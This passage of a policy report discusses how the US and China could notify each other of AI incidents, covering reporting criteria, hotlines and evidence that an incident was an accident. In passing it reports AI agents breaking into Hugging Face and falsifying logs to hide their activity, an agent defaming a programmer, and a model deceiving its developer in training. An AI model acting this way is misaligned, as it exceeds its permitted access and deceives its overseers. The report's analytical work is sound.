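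Early information is poor, so the assessor uses the worst value of D that fits the first reports. This reasoning comes from the economists Arrow and Fisher, who showed in 1974 that when damage may be permanent, there is value in keeping options open until better information arrives. Between rivals, the argument applies to disclosure as well as damage, because officials can't take back a secret once they have shared it. It therefore supports sending a short first report early.

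Gomez and colleagues deliberately let users set different thresholds without changing the questions. That flexibility suits countries with different tolerances for risk, but two rivals would at least need to know each other's thresholds.

### How the criteria handled ten incidents

The team tested the criteria on ten reported incidents, several of which it chose because they were hard to classify. The test resulted in five escalations, two alerts and three discards.

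| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State-backed hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | Crossed a red line in SB 53 |
| The chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent, about 6,700 an hour at the peak | Escalate | Harm across borders |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left its database exposed | Alert | Near miss |
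| Chatbots contributed to psychological harm among users worldwide | Escalate | Irreversible harm across borders |
| An AI agent defamed a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert | Could be severe if many agents did it |
| Indian police disrupted an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | No evidence that AI was involved |
| Israel's armed forces reportedly used AI to select targets in Gaza | Discard | Military |
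| OpenAI allegedly did not tell police about violent chats by a user who later carried out a school shooting in Canada | Discard | AI was not a cause |
| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign with AI-generated news and videos | Escalate | Combined harm at level 4 or 5 |
| A network linked to Russian military intelligence seeded the internet with disinformation for AI models to learn from | Escalate | Harm at level 4 or 5 |

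The Moltbook case shows the questions working as intended. Security researchers got into the database in under three minutes and found about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. They could also have taken over AI agents, some of which had permission to handle money. The company secured the database within hours of hearing from them. The incident involved an AI platform, met no immediate trigger and had no earlier incident to connect it with. The actual harm was only level 2 or 3, and it was neither spreading nor permanent. But at criterion 8, the assessors judged that criminals could have caused level 4 or 5 harm and that other platforms might have the same weakness, so other countries would get an alert.

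The Russian influence campaign exposed a flaw in the search for patterns. Journalists and intelligence analysts did not connect its parts until months or years later. By then the 30-, 60- and 90-day periods had expired, and the criteria have no procedure for reopening them. Three of the four incidents in the group left no meaningful signal in any AI developer's systems, so better reporting by companies would not have revealed the campaign.

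Three of the five escalations involved operations by a state, which would have been unlikely to report itself. Allies could use the criteria to organise a response to such an operation. Between the United States and China, escalating one would amount to an accusation, so a notification agreement can realistically cover only accidents and misuse by private groups.

The team also applied its own rules unevenly. It discarded the ricin plot, although the written rule would keep a case open while AI's role was unclear. It attributes the Grok result to the severity threshold in one passage, but in another it says that the harm never reached level 4 in any category and that the case was escalated only because the harm spread across borders. If a team can be inconsistent about its own criteria, officials from rival governments will disagree about them more often. The test is good evidence of where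 the wording is weak, but ten selected cases can't show how often the criteria would work.

### Military incidents

The Israeli case was the most severe of the ten. According to the allegations, officers spent about 20 seconds reviewing each of 37,000 targets that AI systems had selected, and the strikes caused mass civilian casualties. Israel's armed forces dispute this. Gomez and colleagues estimate the harm at level 5 and think the case would have met several immediate triggers, but excluded it because it was military.

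This is hard to reconcile with criterion 2, which allows "no excluded domains". The team explains that, in practice, existing defence and security bodies would handle military incidents. It suggests adding a "refer out" result to send serious ones to those bodies, and keeping a record of them so that analysts can spot connections with civilian incidents.

For rivals, the exclusion would remove many of the most dangerous cases. The false intelligence report that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship would not count, nor would a crewless vessel that rammed a warship or an AI error in a nuclear warning system. Domestic laws have similar gaps. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used for military, defence or national security purposes, and SB 53 excludes lawful activity by the federal government. A government would therefore get little information about military incidents from these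 laws to share with other states, although its armed forces may have their own reporting rules.

Governments could also misuse an exclusion for military systems. The same model can serve a hospital and a navy, so a government that wanted to hide an accident could call the system military. If it instead reported a military accident as civilian and its rival found out, the rival would have less reason to believe its next report.

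Still, a defence ministry will not describe a failed weapon to an adversary the way a company describes a data leak. A reasonable compromise would be a referral, in which the civilian office says only that an incident happened, that it was not an attack, and that the defence ministry will make contact. This would reveal much less than a full report, and the rival would not have to interpret silence.

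### The criteria applied to the power failure

The invented power failure in state B reveals a different problem. Suppose an assessor in state A applies the criteria at hour 15, when the company has worked out what its agents did. No immediate trigger applies, because the company showed it could stop the agents when it halted them at hour 10. The assessor might put a temporary power cut to 300,000 homes at level 3. All the harm is in B, it is no longer spreading, and engineers can reverse it. The criteria would therefore call for an alert at most, even though B's missiles have been on alert for three hours.

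At hour 9, the same questions would have led to escalation, because the agents were still active in B and only the company in A could stop them. When the company halted its agents, the incident became less urgent under the criteria, but in the example the halt also convinced B's leaders that A's government was in control.

The criteria measure harm and spread, which makes sense for organising a joint response. Rivals also need to ask whether another state could reasonably mistake the event for a deliberate act. In the power failure, another state could have done so from hour 3, when a naval base lost electricity during a dispute. Answering the question requires some judgement about what a rival knows and fears, but officials can answer it before they know the full extent of the harm.

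### Reporting rules that already exist

Governments can report only the incidents they know about, so domestic reporting rules limit what any international agreement can achieve. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the main domestic rules. The table shows the rules as of mid-2026.

| Rule | What it asks for | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
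| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Report within two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five for serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights | Voluntary, in place since July 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Law, in effect since January 2026 |
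| New York's RAISE Act | Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025 |
| China's emergency-response guidelines for generative AI | Sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and respond in four phases | Guidance, issued in September 2025 |
| China's Cybersecurity Law | Monitor and assess AI risks | Law, amended in October 2025 |

The EU code is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with binding duties in the AI Act. Those that don't sign it must show equivalent compliance in another way. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could start enforcing those duties in August 2026.

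The code's deadlines are still too long for a crisis between rivals. The power failure nearly led to a strike within 24 hours, half the time the code allows for its most urgent reports. Its five-day deadline is as long as OpenAI took to say that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The two-day deadline might not apply to a power cut that engineers repaired the same day, because it covers only irreversible disruption. The code allows near misses to be reported in a follow-up, due every four weeks, or in a final report up to 60 days after the incident is over.

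The Chinese guidelines cover AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models, among other incidents. They also recommend automated, real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs, which could help a company notice trouble early. Zhang and colleagues judge that China's rules mainly address harmful content and security problems and do less to prevent catastrophes.

China and the United States could probably agree on what counts as a disaster. Zhang and colleagues define an AI catastrophe as an event that could cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. They find this consistent with the most severe tier in China's natural disaster plan and with California's definition of catastrophic risk, which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. But this would be a poor threshold for notification, because by the time an incident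 reached it, the rival would already know that something terrible had happened.

In the United States, companies send these reports to state authorities, such as California's Office of Emergency Services, which has no role in relations with Beijing. To report incidents to Beijing, the federal government would need its own reporting rule or a quick way to get the information from the states.

### What cyber rules miss

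Many countries already have cybersecurity laws that require companies to report attacks quickly, though these may not be a ready-made solution for reporting between states. Under the EU's NIS2 directive, organisations in sectors such as energy, banking and health must send an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month.

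These rules measure harm to the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data and services. A chatbot that helps a terrorist design a pathogen may damage none of these, since every computer involved could be working normally. The same is true of a model that deceives its developer during training, or an AI-written intelligence report that sends troops to the wrong ship.

Cyber rules also put most of the reporting burden on the victim. In the power failure, the operator in B would correctly report an intrusion without knowing that AI agents were responsible. The company in A was not attacked, so it might have nothing to report. Gomez and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of the rules, because incidents are reported where the damage appears, but the cause may be in another country. A useful agreement would therefore also require reports from the company whose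 system caused the incident.

### What an unofficial group can draft

*Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a 2026 study by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues for the Geneva Graduate Institute, asked experts which kinds of cooperation were feasible. Respondents most often chose capacity building, incident reporting and shared classifications of risk. They considered the least feasible to be sharing details of advanced models and sharing access to computing power.

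The general survey had only 17 respondents, so each counts for about 6% of the result. They included diplomats, technical experts, academics and company staff, but few came from the private sector and men were overrepresented. Many skipped the open-ended questions. The study focused on Latin America and used African countries for comparison, so it is weak evidence of what the US and Chinese governments would accept. Its Latin American respondents generally rated the effectiveness of informal diplomacy as low.

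The ranking is still plausible, because governments can agree on categories without revealing anything about a particular model. But a detailed incident report may reveal what a model can do, which is the information respondents thought states were least willing to share. Drafters therefore need to design a report that is useful without those details.

An unofficial group should start with definitions. Gomez and Machado (2026) argue in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that triggers cannot work until it is clear what counts as an incident and who has which data at each stage. The Brookings and Tsinghua glossaries are a starting point for the terminology. The group could then list what a company can observe within an hour, such as unexpected traffic to a foreign network, and base the triggers on that list.

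It could also draft a severity scale based on the action each level requires. The following is an illustration:

| Level | Test | What the government sends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Harm is minor and stays at home | Nothing |
| 2 | The same failure could affect systems in other countries | A technical summary every three months |
| 3 | An AI system has entered a foreign network, or another state could mistake the event for a deliberate act | A short message within an hour, even if the cause is uncertain |
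| 4 | The developer cannot stop a dangerous system, or the incident affects nuclear forces | An immediate message to national leaders |

The quarterly summaries would keep most of the noise away from the officials who handle emergencies. At level 3, a sample report helps more than another definition, because it shows how little a government needs to disclose. For the power failure, A could have sent this soon after hour 10:

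> AI agents run by a company in our country may have entered a power operator's network in your port city today. The company has halted them. We know of no government order to enter the network and are still checking. We will send more within three hours.

Before putting its missiles on alert, B learns from the message that the company caused the halt. The message does not name the model, explain how the agents got in or describe the safeguards that failed. B might not believe the message, and would need a secure way to receive it and evidence to check it against.

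Participants in the London session of the Athens Roundtable discussed common reporting frameworks and early-warning protocols, according to The Future Society's *2025 Athens Roundtable Report*.

The group should test a draft before passing it to officials. The American and Chinese members could separately read 20 invented incidents and decide which ones to report. If each side chose to report half of them, they would agree on about 10 by chance. Agreement on 14 would be only 40% of the way from chance to full agreement, since (14 − 10) / (20 − 10) = 0.4. The members would then discuss the six incidents they disagreed on, rewrite the wording that caused the disagreement and repeat the test with new incidents.

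## Communication channels and proof that an incident was an accident

A short first message about the power failure in state B would help only if it reached someone who could act on it and had a reason to believe it. Governments have worked since the Cold War on getting messages to the right person, and they know a good deal about how to do it. Giving that person a reason to believe the message is harder, because a state that had ordered an attack might send the same words.

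### Lessons from Cold War channels

The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 was a pair of teleprinters. Under the two governments' *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), messages travelled by telegraph cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington in English, so neither had to rely on the other's translation. Each government made the coding tapes that the other needed to read its messages and delivered them through the embassies, so a forger without the tapes could not have produced a readable message.

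During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the United States used the hotline to prevent Moscow from misreading American fleet movements in the Mediterranean. Leaders can't deal with every missile test and exercise, so in 1987 the two governments agreed to add nuclear risk reduction centres for more routine notices.

The American senators who promoted the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers wanted them to help manage crises. According to *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023), the governments gave them the narrower job of passing on information that treaties required. That job kept the channel in regular use, and the two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notices under the New START treaty alone. The notices had standard formats, so staff could send them without asking a minister each time.

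Watch officers at the American centre work three eight-hour shifts, and one who knows Russian is always on duty, according to *NRRC Watch Center*, an archived description of its work. They exchange test messages with Moscow every two hours. The centre has two backup sites and uses both satellites and undersea cables, according to Hammer (2023) in *Inside the Little-Known U.S. Arms Control Center in Daily Contact With Russia*.

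These precautions were useful on 11 September 2001. The United States had raised its military alert level, and the attack on the Pentagon had cut the usual military link to Moscow, so the State Department used the centre to tell Russia that the alert was "not directed at Russia". This is probably the closest precedent for a message about an AI accident, but the United States had the unusual advantage that people in Moscow could see on television why its forces were on alert.

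A notice can also reach the right country but the wrong office. In 1995 Norwegian scientists told the Russian foreign ministry that they were about to launch a research rocket. The notice never reached the defence ministry. When Russia's early warning system detected the rocket, President Yeltsin put nuclear forces on high alert. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think that a notice sent through the Russian risk reduction centre, which belongs to the defence ministry, would have prevented the scare. They admit there is little public evidence of how much the centres have reduced the risk of war overall.

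The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement was meant to stop American and Soviet warships and aircraft from harassing each other at close range. The two navies agreed not to simulate attacks by aiming weapons at each other's ships, and to use a shared set of signals. They also agreed to exchange information about collisions through their naval attachés and to meet every year to review what had gone wrong. *Strengthening Resilience in 21st Century Crisis Communications* (Wehsener and Mishra, 2023) reports that participants in a London workshop in May 2023 thought arrangements between operational commanders often work better than political ones because lives are immediately at stake. AI agents on a computer network have no captain to signal to, but governments could easily copy the annual review.

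The 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, adopted after Chernobyl, is the best model for what a message should contain. A state must first report what happened, when and exactly where. It then adds details as they become available, including the cause, which may be "assumed or established". Each state also names a contact point that is always available, and must answer requests for more information as far as is practicable.

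### China's unanswered calls

The United States and China have had a leaders' hotline since 1998 and a defence telephone link since 2008. Under their Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), also from 1998, officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. They met in Hawaii in May 2026 and in Shanghai in November, and reviewed how the two sides had followed their rules for close encounters, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The meetings are useful for learning from incidents, but they are too infrequent for urgent messages.

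Hotlines between the United States and China have often failed in crises. Beijing did not answer American calls after US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, cites both cases. In 2023, after a Chinese balloon flew across the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his counterpart on the defence link. China's armed forces did not connect the call, according to Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat.

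Accounts differ on whether China formally suspended the link, though the difference would have mattered little to an American officer trying to use it. China suspended it in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Elmgren and Koh say that China never formally suspended it, but made it effectively unusable by cancelling related military talks.

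*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) collects several explanations for the refusal in 2023. Some researchers thought China's armed forces see transparency as a disadvantage and believe hotlines make increasingly brazen behaviour seem normal. Another thought Chinese officers fear being blamed for a mistake or taking the message to their superiors. New equipment would not change the armed forces' view of transparency and hotlines, but the officers' fear might matter less if those on duty had standing orders to accept every message and pass it on.

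China did take a call during the war scare of 2020. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) reports that General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, allegedly told his counterpart, "If we're going to attack, I'm going to call you ahead of time." China was frightened then and wanted reassurance, whereas it was angry or embarrassed when it ignored calls. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but an AI accident could easily leave Beijing frightened, angry or embarrassed.

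The defence link is slow even when both governments are willing to talk. Elmgren and Koh report that callers must give 48 hours' notice, so in the power-failure example, B would have struck long before the call.

### Proposals for an AI channel

Elmgren and Koh of IAPS published their proposal after President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. They want a voluntary channel for technical information about shared dangers, such as malfunctions, loss of control and the theft of models by criminals. Governments would deal with clearly hostile acts through other channels. Civilian agencies would run the proposed channel because political disputes are more likely to disrupt military contacts.

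They would also keep arguments about attribution out of the channel, which would stop it from filling up with accusations. But the channel can't avoid the subject altogether. If a government reports that a company's agents entered a foreign network, it has already said who did it, and the recipient will immediately ask whether anyone ordered it.

IAPS has also published a broader design, by Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. It would have four functions:

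1. Develop shared definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents.
2. Routinely exchange information about risks, incidents and each country's rules.
3. Establish procedures for notifying each other of incidents.
4. Consult after an incident and review what happened.

A coordinating group led by appointed representatives would oversee several military and non-military subgroups. Members would include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry. The governments would adapt their existing defence channels to handle physical accidents involving military AI, such as a drone collision.

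Godek and Elmgren based this structure on the MMCA, a good model for definitions, routine exchanges and reviews, but not for urgent notification, which needs people on duty at night. They would introduce the structure in phases. Starting with definitions and a list of contacts would make sense, since neither reveals anything secret. Their structure also includes industry, which improves on the governments' own plans. The lack of private-sector involvement in those plans is one reason for doubt about the alert system discussed in The Straits Times.

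Beijing might demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier arrangements. Elmgren and Koh think the best protection is for both governments to be about equally worried, so that neither is doing the other a favour. They have seen signs of this since the release of Anthropic's Mythos.

Ruhl, who manages a Founders Pledge fund, would also accept an agreement between the two governments to discuss AI incidents on their existing lines. The model is the 1971 US-Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents, which required each side to report at once any accidental, unauthorised or "unexplained" incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war. An AI agreement should keep the word "unexplained", which serves the same purpose as "doubt" in the P5 experts' proposal. Ruhl suggests it could also require notice of major training runs, as the 1971 agreement did for some missile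 launches. Governments would probably resist this, because a rival would learn which capabilities they were about to gain.

For military accidents, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre have proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement", mainly for systems at sea and in the air. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a workshop in Washington where the Center for a New American Security tested the idea. Founders Pledge helped fund the project, which covered remotely piloted systems as well as autonomous ones because the two differ in their software, which a rival cannot check from a distance. A draft paper found that the US-China rules for encounters at sea define military vessels in a way that seems to exclude uncrewed ones.

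The workshop considered signals or markings that would show how autonomous a system was, and areas where neither side would use autonomous systems. Another idea was a "shoot second" declaration, in which a state promises that its armed autonomous systems will fire only if somebody fires at them. Markings are easy to abuse, because an operator can change the software without changing the marking. A "shoot second" promise would not prevent mistakes like that of the cruiser *Gettysburg*, whose crew fired because they thought a missile was coming at them.

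CATALINK, an Institute for Security and Technology project that focuses mainly on equipment, would give the leaders of all nuclear-armed states a shared hotline, which they now lack. It grew out of international meetings the institute held in 2019. *The CATALINK Brief* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) describes three parts: a simple device called the Puck, on which a leader would type a text message; software called the Broker, which would choose a route; and a permanent mesh network using several kinds of radio link, which would carry the message if ordinary networks had failed. The designs are public, so each state could build its own devices from parts it trusted. Switzerland and Germany support the project, but in May 2026 the institute was still trying to interest the nuclear-armed states.

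CATALINK would be a good backup if an AI system had disrupted normal communications. It would not be enough on its own, because two presidents can't work out which servers to disconnect by exchanging short texts. Some participants in the 2023 workshop thought such a system might be more useful to commanders. The workshop also found that people sometimes conduct backchannel diplomacy on WhatsApp and Signal, mostly on personal phones. This is convenient, but it is a poor way to send a message that a nuclear power might act on.

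### A possible design

The following design combines the most useful parts of these proposals and precedents.

| Part of the channel | Suggested arrangement |
| --- | --- |
| People at each end | A watch officer who reads the other side's language, an AI specialist on call and a defence liaison officer |
| Hours | Day and night, with a test message every two hours |
| Authentication | Text on equipment separate from the internet, with keys that officials exchange in person |
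| First message | What happened, where and when, whether it is continuing, the assumed cause and the time of the next message |
| Follow-up | An automatic receipt, a call between technical staff the same day and a joint review within a month |
| The company | Reports to its own government and keeps an engineer available for questions |

Elmgren and Koh would have the State Department, which already runs the American risk reduction centre, take the lead for the United States. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main contact with leading AI companies, would support it. The Chinese hosts could be the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI. Each pair of agencies would include both diplomats to deliver messages and specialists who can understand them.

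The Norwegian case is a reason to add the defence liaison. In the power failure, the officers in charge of B's missiles most needed A's message, and a civilian agency might have taken hours to reach them. Adding the armed forces makes the channel more vulnerable to political disputes. But the liaison officer would only pass messages on, so the civilian agencies could keep working if a government withdrew that officer.

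Washington and Beijing are 12 or 13 hours apart, so one capital's working day is the other's night. A government needs more than four full-time staff to fill one seat for all 168 hours of the week, even before holidays and illness. This would cost far less than a single warship, but officials may resent paying for staff who usually have little to do. Regular tests and routine notices would give the staff work and reveal faults early.

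Shoker and colleagues distinguish between doubts about whether a message is genuine and doubts about who authorised an action. Keys exchanged in person help show that a message is genuine. Text is safer than a telephone call now that AI can imitate a leader's voice, and an embassy can confirm the most serious messages. The channel needs separate equipment because the AI system that caused the incident might otherwise be able to read or change the governments' messages. To address doubts about authorisation, the sender should state whether any official ordered the action.

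Before agreeing in September 2026 to set up an AI channel, the US and China proposed using one to warn each other when an autonomous system did something that might look like an attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*. Such a warning should separate what the sender has confirmed from what it assumes, so that a rival is less likely to mistake a later correction, such as OpenAI's after the Medicare breach, for a lie.

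The company's engineers should join the technical call because they can answer questions that diplomats can't, but the company shouldn't negotiate with a foreign government. The two governments would have to agree beforehand on what the engineers may reveal. Otherwise, company lawyers might spend the first hours of the crisis deciding whether anyone could speak.

### Why "it was an accident" may not be believed

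After bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the United States told China that the strike was a mistake. The CIA had wrongly identified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. President Clinton apologised, an American envoy took a detailed explanation to Beijing, and the United States later paid compensation. The Chinese government still called the explanation unconvincing.

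Its scepticism was understandable. The explanation was weak evidence because Washington would probably have given it whether or not the incident was an accident. A delegate's denial of a secret programme is weak evidence for the same reason.

Suppose B's leaders think an incident is equally likely to have been an accident or an attack by A. They also assume that A would send a message blaming an accident after 95% of real accidents and 80% of attacks. Across 100 accidents and 100 attacks, B would receive 95 true messages and 80 false ones. Receiving the message should therefore lower the leaders' estimate of the chance of an attack only from 50% to about 46% (80 of 175).

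Checkable evidence can be much more informative. If A could produce it after 70% of accidents but only 7% of attacks, B would see it in 77 of the same 200 cases. Only seven of those would be attacks, so the evidence alone would lower the chance of an attack to about 9%.

| What B receives | After accidents | After attacks | Chance that it was an attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A message | 95% | 80% | 46% |
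| No message | 5% | 20% | 80% |
| Checkable evidence | 70% | 7% | 9% |
| No checkable evidence | 30% | 93% | 76% |

A should still send the message because, although it does little to reassure B, B would be alarmed not to receive it. A should also be careful about promising evidence it may not be able to find, because B's estimate rises to 76% once B has waited long enough to conclude that none is coming.

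If the message and the evidence are independent, together they lower the chance of an attack to about 8%, barely lower than with the evidence alone. The message is useful mainly because it tells B to wait for the evidence.

As with false nuclear alarms, the result depends on the starting estimate. In a bitter standoff, B might start by putting the chance of an attack at 90%, and the same evidence would then lower it to about 47%. The result also depends on how easily an attacker could fake the evidence. If attackers could do so 35% of the time, the 9% in the table would become 33%. Real analysts would have to guess these numbers and would probably disagree about them.

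Sometimes the government sending the message won't know whether "accident" is the right word. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Its Aegis combat system had first identified the airliner as a military aircraft. As Shoker and colleagues recount, the system later corrected itself, but the operators relied on its first reading. The commander of a nearby American ship had identified the airliner correctly, but he trusted Aegis more and did not share his assessment. No single machine or person fully explains the result. After a similar event involving AI, a government's statement that nobody had ordered an attack on a civilian aircraft would be more accurate than blaming the software, and easier to defend later.

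### Evidence that does not give away secrets

Paul Triolo told VOA that how long an incident channel lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. The most useful evidence that an incident was an accident therefore reveals little about the AI system and is hard for an attacker to produce.

Technical details of the intrusion would show where it came from but not whether anyone had ordered it. A could list the servers that the agents used and the times when they entered B's network, and B could compare the list with its own records. But A would know these details even if it had ordered the intrusion.

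Records from before the crisis are better, provided that B can tell when A's company made them. Cryptography can show this. A hash function turns any file into a short code, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different code. The company could calculate a code for each entry in its logs and deposit the codes every hour with an organisation in a neutral country. After the power failure, it could show B the agents' original question about electricity demand and the engineer's note about halting them. B could check that both entries matched the codes deposited at the time, and the company could keep the rest secret.

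The codes would show only that nobody had changed the entries since the deposit, and the entries might have been false from the start. According to VOA, the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A company should therefore use a system its agents can't reach to record what they do. B would also want the independent records from C.

Break-ins in A itself would also be good evidence. An attacker could damage its own side to create an alibi, but this would take planning and might go wrong.

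Actions are some of the most convincing evidence. A could halt every similar agent, tell B how to detect and block any that remained, and postpone its naval exercise. These steps would be convincing because an attacker would lose its weapon, and perhaps the operation that the attack was meant to support, while an innocent government would lose little. A would still have to word its technical advice carefully, because instructions for blocking an agent may also reveal how the agent gets in.

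More thorough checks would take days or months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers how governments could check each other's compliance with AI agreements, and some of its methods could also help after an accident. One is to repeat part of a computation in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets. Another is to use chips with a protected area that runs only code both sides have approved and hides the data from both. The paper also recommends interviews and whistleblower protection, which need no new technology.

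Scher and Thiergart warn that most of these methods need years of development, and that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. AI agents can also behave differently each time they run, so repeating a computation might not reproduce the incident even if A's account were true. These methods are better suited to the review afterwards than to the first day.

The two governments could agree in advance on a few experts from a third country to call on during that first day. The company would show them its sensitive logs, and they would tell B only whether the logs supported A's account. Both governments would have to trust the experts, and the experts would have to be able to start work within hours. Unofficial dialogues could help find them, because participants already know which foreign specialists the other side respects.

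### When leaders choose silence

None of this helps if the other government refuses to communicate. Kimmel warns that the balloon incident could preview what happens to a hotline after a politically sensitive AI incident. Wehsener and Mishra report that some participants in the London workshop thought certain states may not want open lines, because the danger of war gives them an advantage over their rivals.

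The objection is strongest against telephone calls between leaders. Austin's call failed because someone in Beijing had to accept it and nobody did. A text message arrives without being accepted, and officials can read it even while their leaders refuse to speak. Receiving it also requires no public gesture, so a government can stay angry in public and still learn that the agents have stopped.

Technical lines have a better record of surviving political crises. After Russia suspended New START in February 2023, the risk reduction centres kept exchanging test messages and notices of missile launches, but American officials told Hammer that the number of Russian notices would probably fall to less than 10% of the 2019 level. A line with so little traffic can still carry a warning, but it gives each side much less information for judging that warning.

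It may be hard to persuade Beijing to accept a similar arrangement. The risk reduction centres depend on junior staff being free to send standard messages, and Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe a Chinese government that is not used to routine communications without constant oversight from above. China does have some relevant experience, since it already exchanges notices of missile launches with Russia.

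Routine use also makes silence more informative. In the example, A normally explains its accidents, so its silence raises B's estimate of an attack from 50% to 80%. Suppose instead that A sends a message after only 30% of accidents and 25% of attacks. Its silence would then raise B's estimate to only about 52%, so B would learn almost nothing from it and A would have little reason to break it. If the two governments regularly exchanged notices about minor incidents, silence after a serious one would be more suspicious, and each would have more reason to send a message.

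A communication channel can't stop a leader who wants a crisis. Gottemoeller and Zhukov argue that the risk reduction centres could do nothing about Russia's nuclear threats over Ukraine because the centres were meant to prevent misunderstandings.

A government that has caused an accident should plan for getting no reply. It can keep sending updates, ask a third country to repeat them, and use unofficial contacts to find out whether anyone is reading them. It can also move its forces in ways that the other side's satellites will see. But the other side could misread even a withdrawal, as the Chinese team did with the aircraft carrier in Swaine's simulation, so the government should tell it beforehand where the ships are going and why.

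## From unofficial talks to government agreements

Two Americans with experience of both government and unofficial talks say Track II helped produce agreements between Washington and Beijing. Sarah Beran, a former diplomat, cites the military talks that resumed in 2023, and Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, cites the 2024 statement that humans should control nuclear weapons. The AI incident channel that the two governments promised in September 2026 may be a third case, although no one with similar experience appears to have said so publicly. In all three cases, it is hard to tell what the governments would have done without the unofficial talks.

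### The return of military talks in 2023

After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled talks between regional commanders, policy talks between the defence ministries and the regular meetings on safety at sea. Beran, the top China official on President Biden's National Security Council during the freeze, told KPBS that officials "floated some ideas" in Track II dialogues about the level at which military talks might resume and what they might cover. The officials then returned to formal channels to negotiate. Biden and Xi agreed to restore the contacts when they met in Woodside, California, in November 2023.

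This is the best testimony in the three cases, because Beran was senior enough to know how the administration had used the dialogues and describes specific steps rather than a general benefit. But Beran was about to become president of the National Committee on US-China Relations, which runs such dialogues, and so had a reason to speak well of them. Chinese officials might remember the same exchanges differently.

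Official relations were also changing at the time. Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, asked for military talks when he visited Beijing in June 2023, but did not secure them. One obstacle was the American sanctions on China's defence minister, Li Shangfu, which Beijing gave as a reason for refusing a meeting with the US defence secretary. China removed Li from office in October, three weeks before the Woodside summit.

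The agreement mainly restored what China had cancelled. Washington may have learned from unofficial talks which meetings Beijing would accept first, making an agreement easier to reach once both leaders wanted one. The ideas also came originally from the US government. The case is therefore better evidence that officials can use Track II to test a proposal than that outside experts can change officials' minds.

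### Geneva and the statement on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi had also agreed at Woodside to hold government talks on AI, which took place in Geneva in May 2024. In a Brookings article, Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander describe a mismatch between the delegations. The United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. The conversation drifted from AI risks towards politics and trade.

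Six months later, Biden and Xi met in Peru and affirmed the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. Shanahan, who had taken part in unofficial talks on military AI, told KPBS that this was "only possible by years of quiet dialogue at the Track Two level". The order of events fits his account. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue had been discussing military AI since 2019, and the official meeting in Geneva had apparently achieved little.

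But Shanahan's claim is much stronger than Beran's. Showing that an agreement was *only* possible because of unofficial talks would require ruling out every other route to it. Having left government by then, Shanahan could know what the experts had discussed but not necessarily why the two presidents agreed. The published account doesn't name an official who took up the idea or a draft that passed from a dialogue to a ministry.

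MacCarthy and Schonander think instead that each government had its own reasons for keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons, that neither made its policy depend on the other's, and that they negotiated only when and where to announce the commitment. This fits the American record, because the United States had already made the same commitment with Britain and France in 2022. Officials were also discussing AI through other channels. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, raised its risks in Beijing in August 2024.

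That explanation does not fully explain the timing, because China had declined to endorse the Seoul blueprint on military AI, which included the same principle, only two months earlier. China may have preferred to make the statement with the United States rather than with 60 other countries. Or years of unofficial discussion may have persuaded Chinese officials that the sentence carried no hidden obligations, such as accepting inspections. The second possibility is plausible, but the only evidence for it is one participant's opinion. An early draft from one of the dialogues or a Chinese official's recollections would be much stronger evidence.

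### The talks move to the trade negotiators

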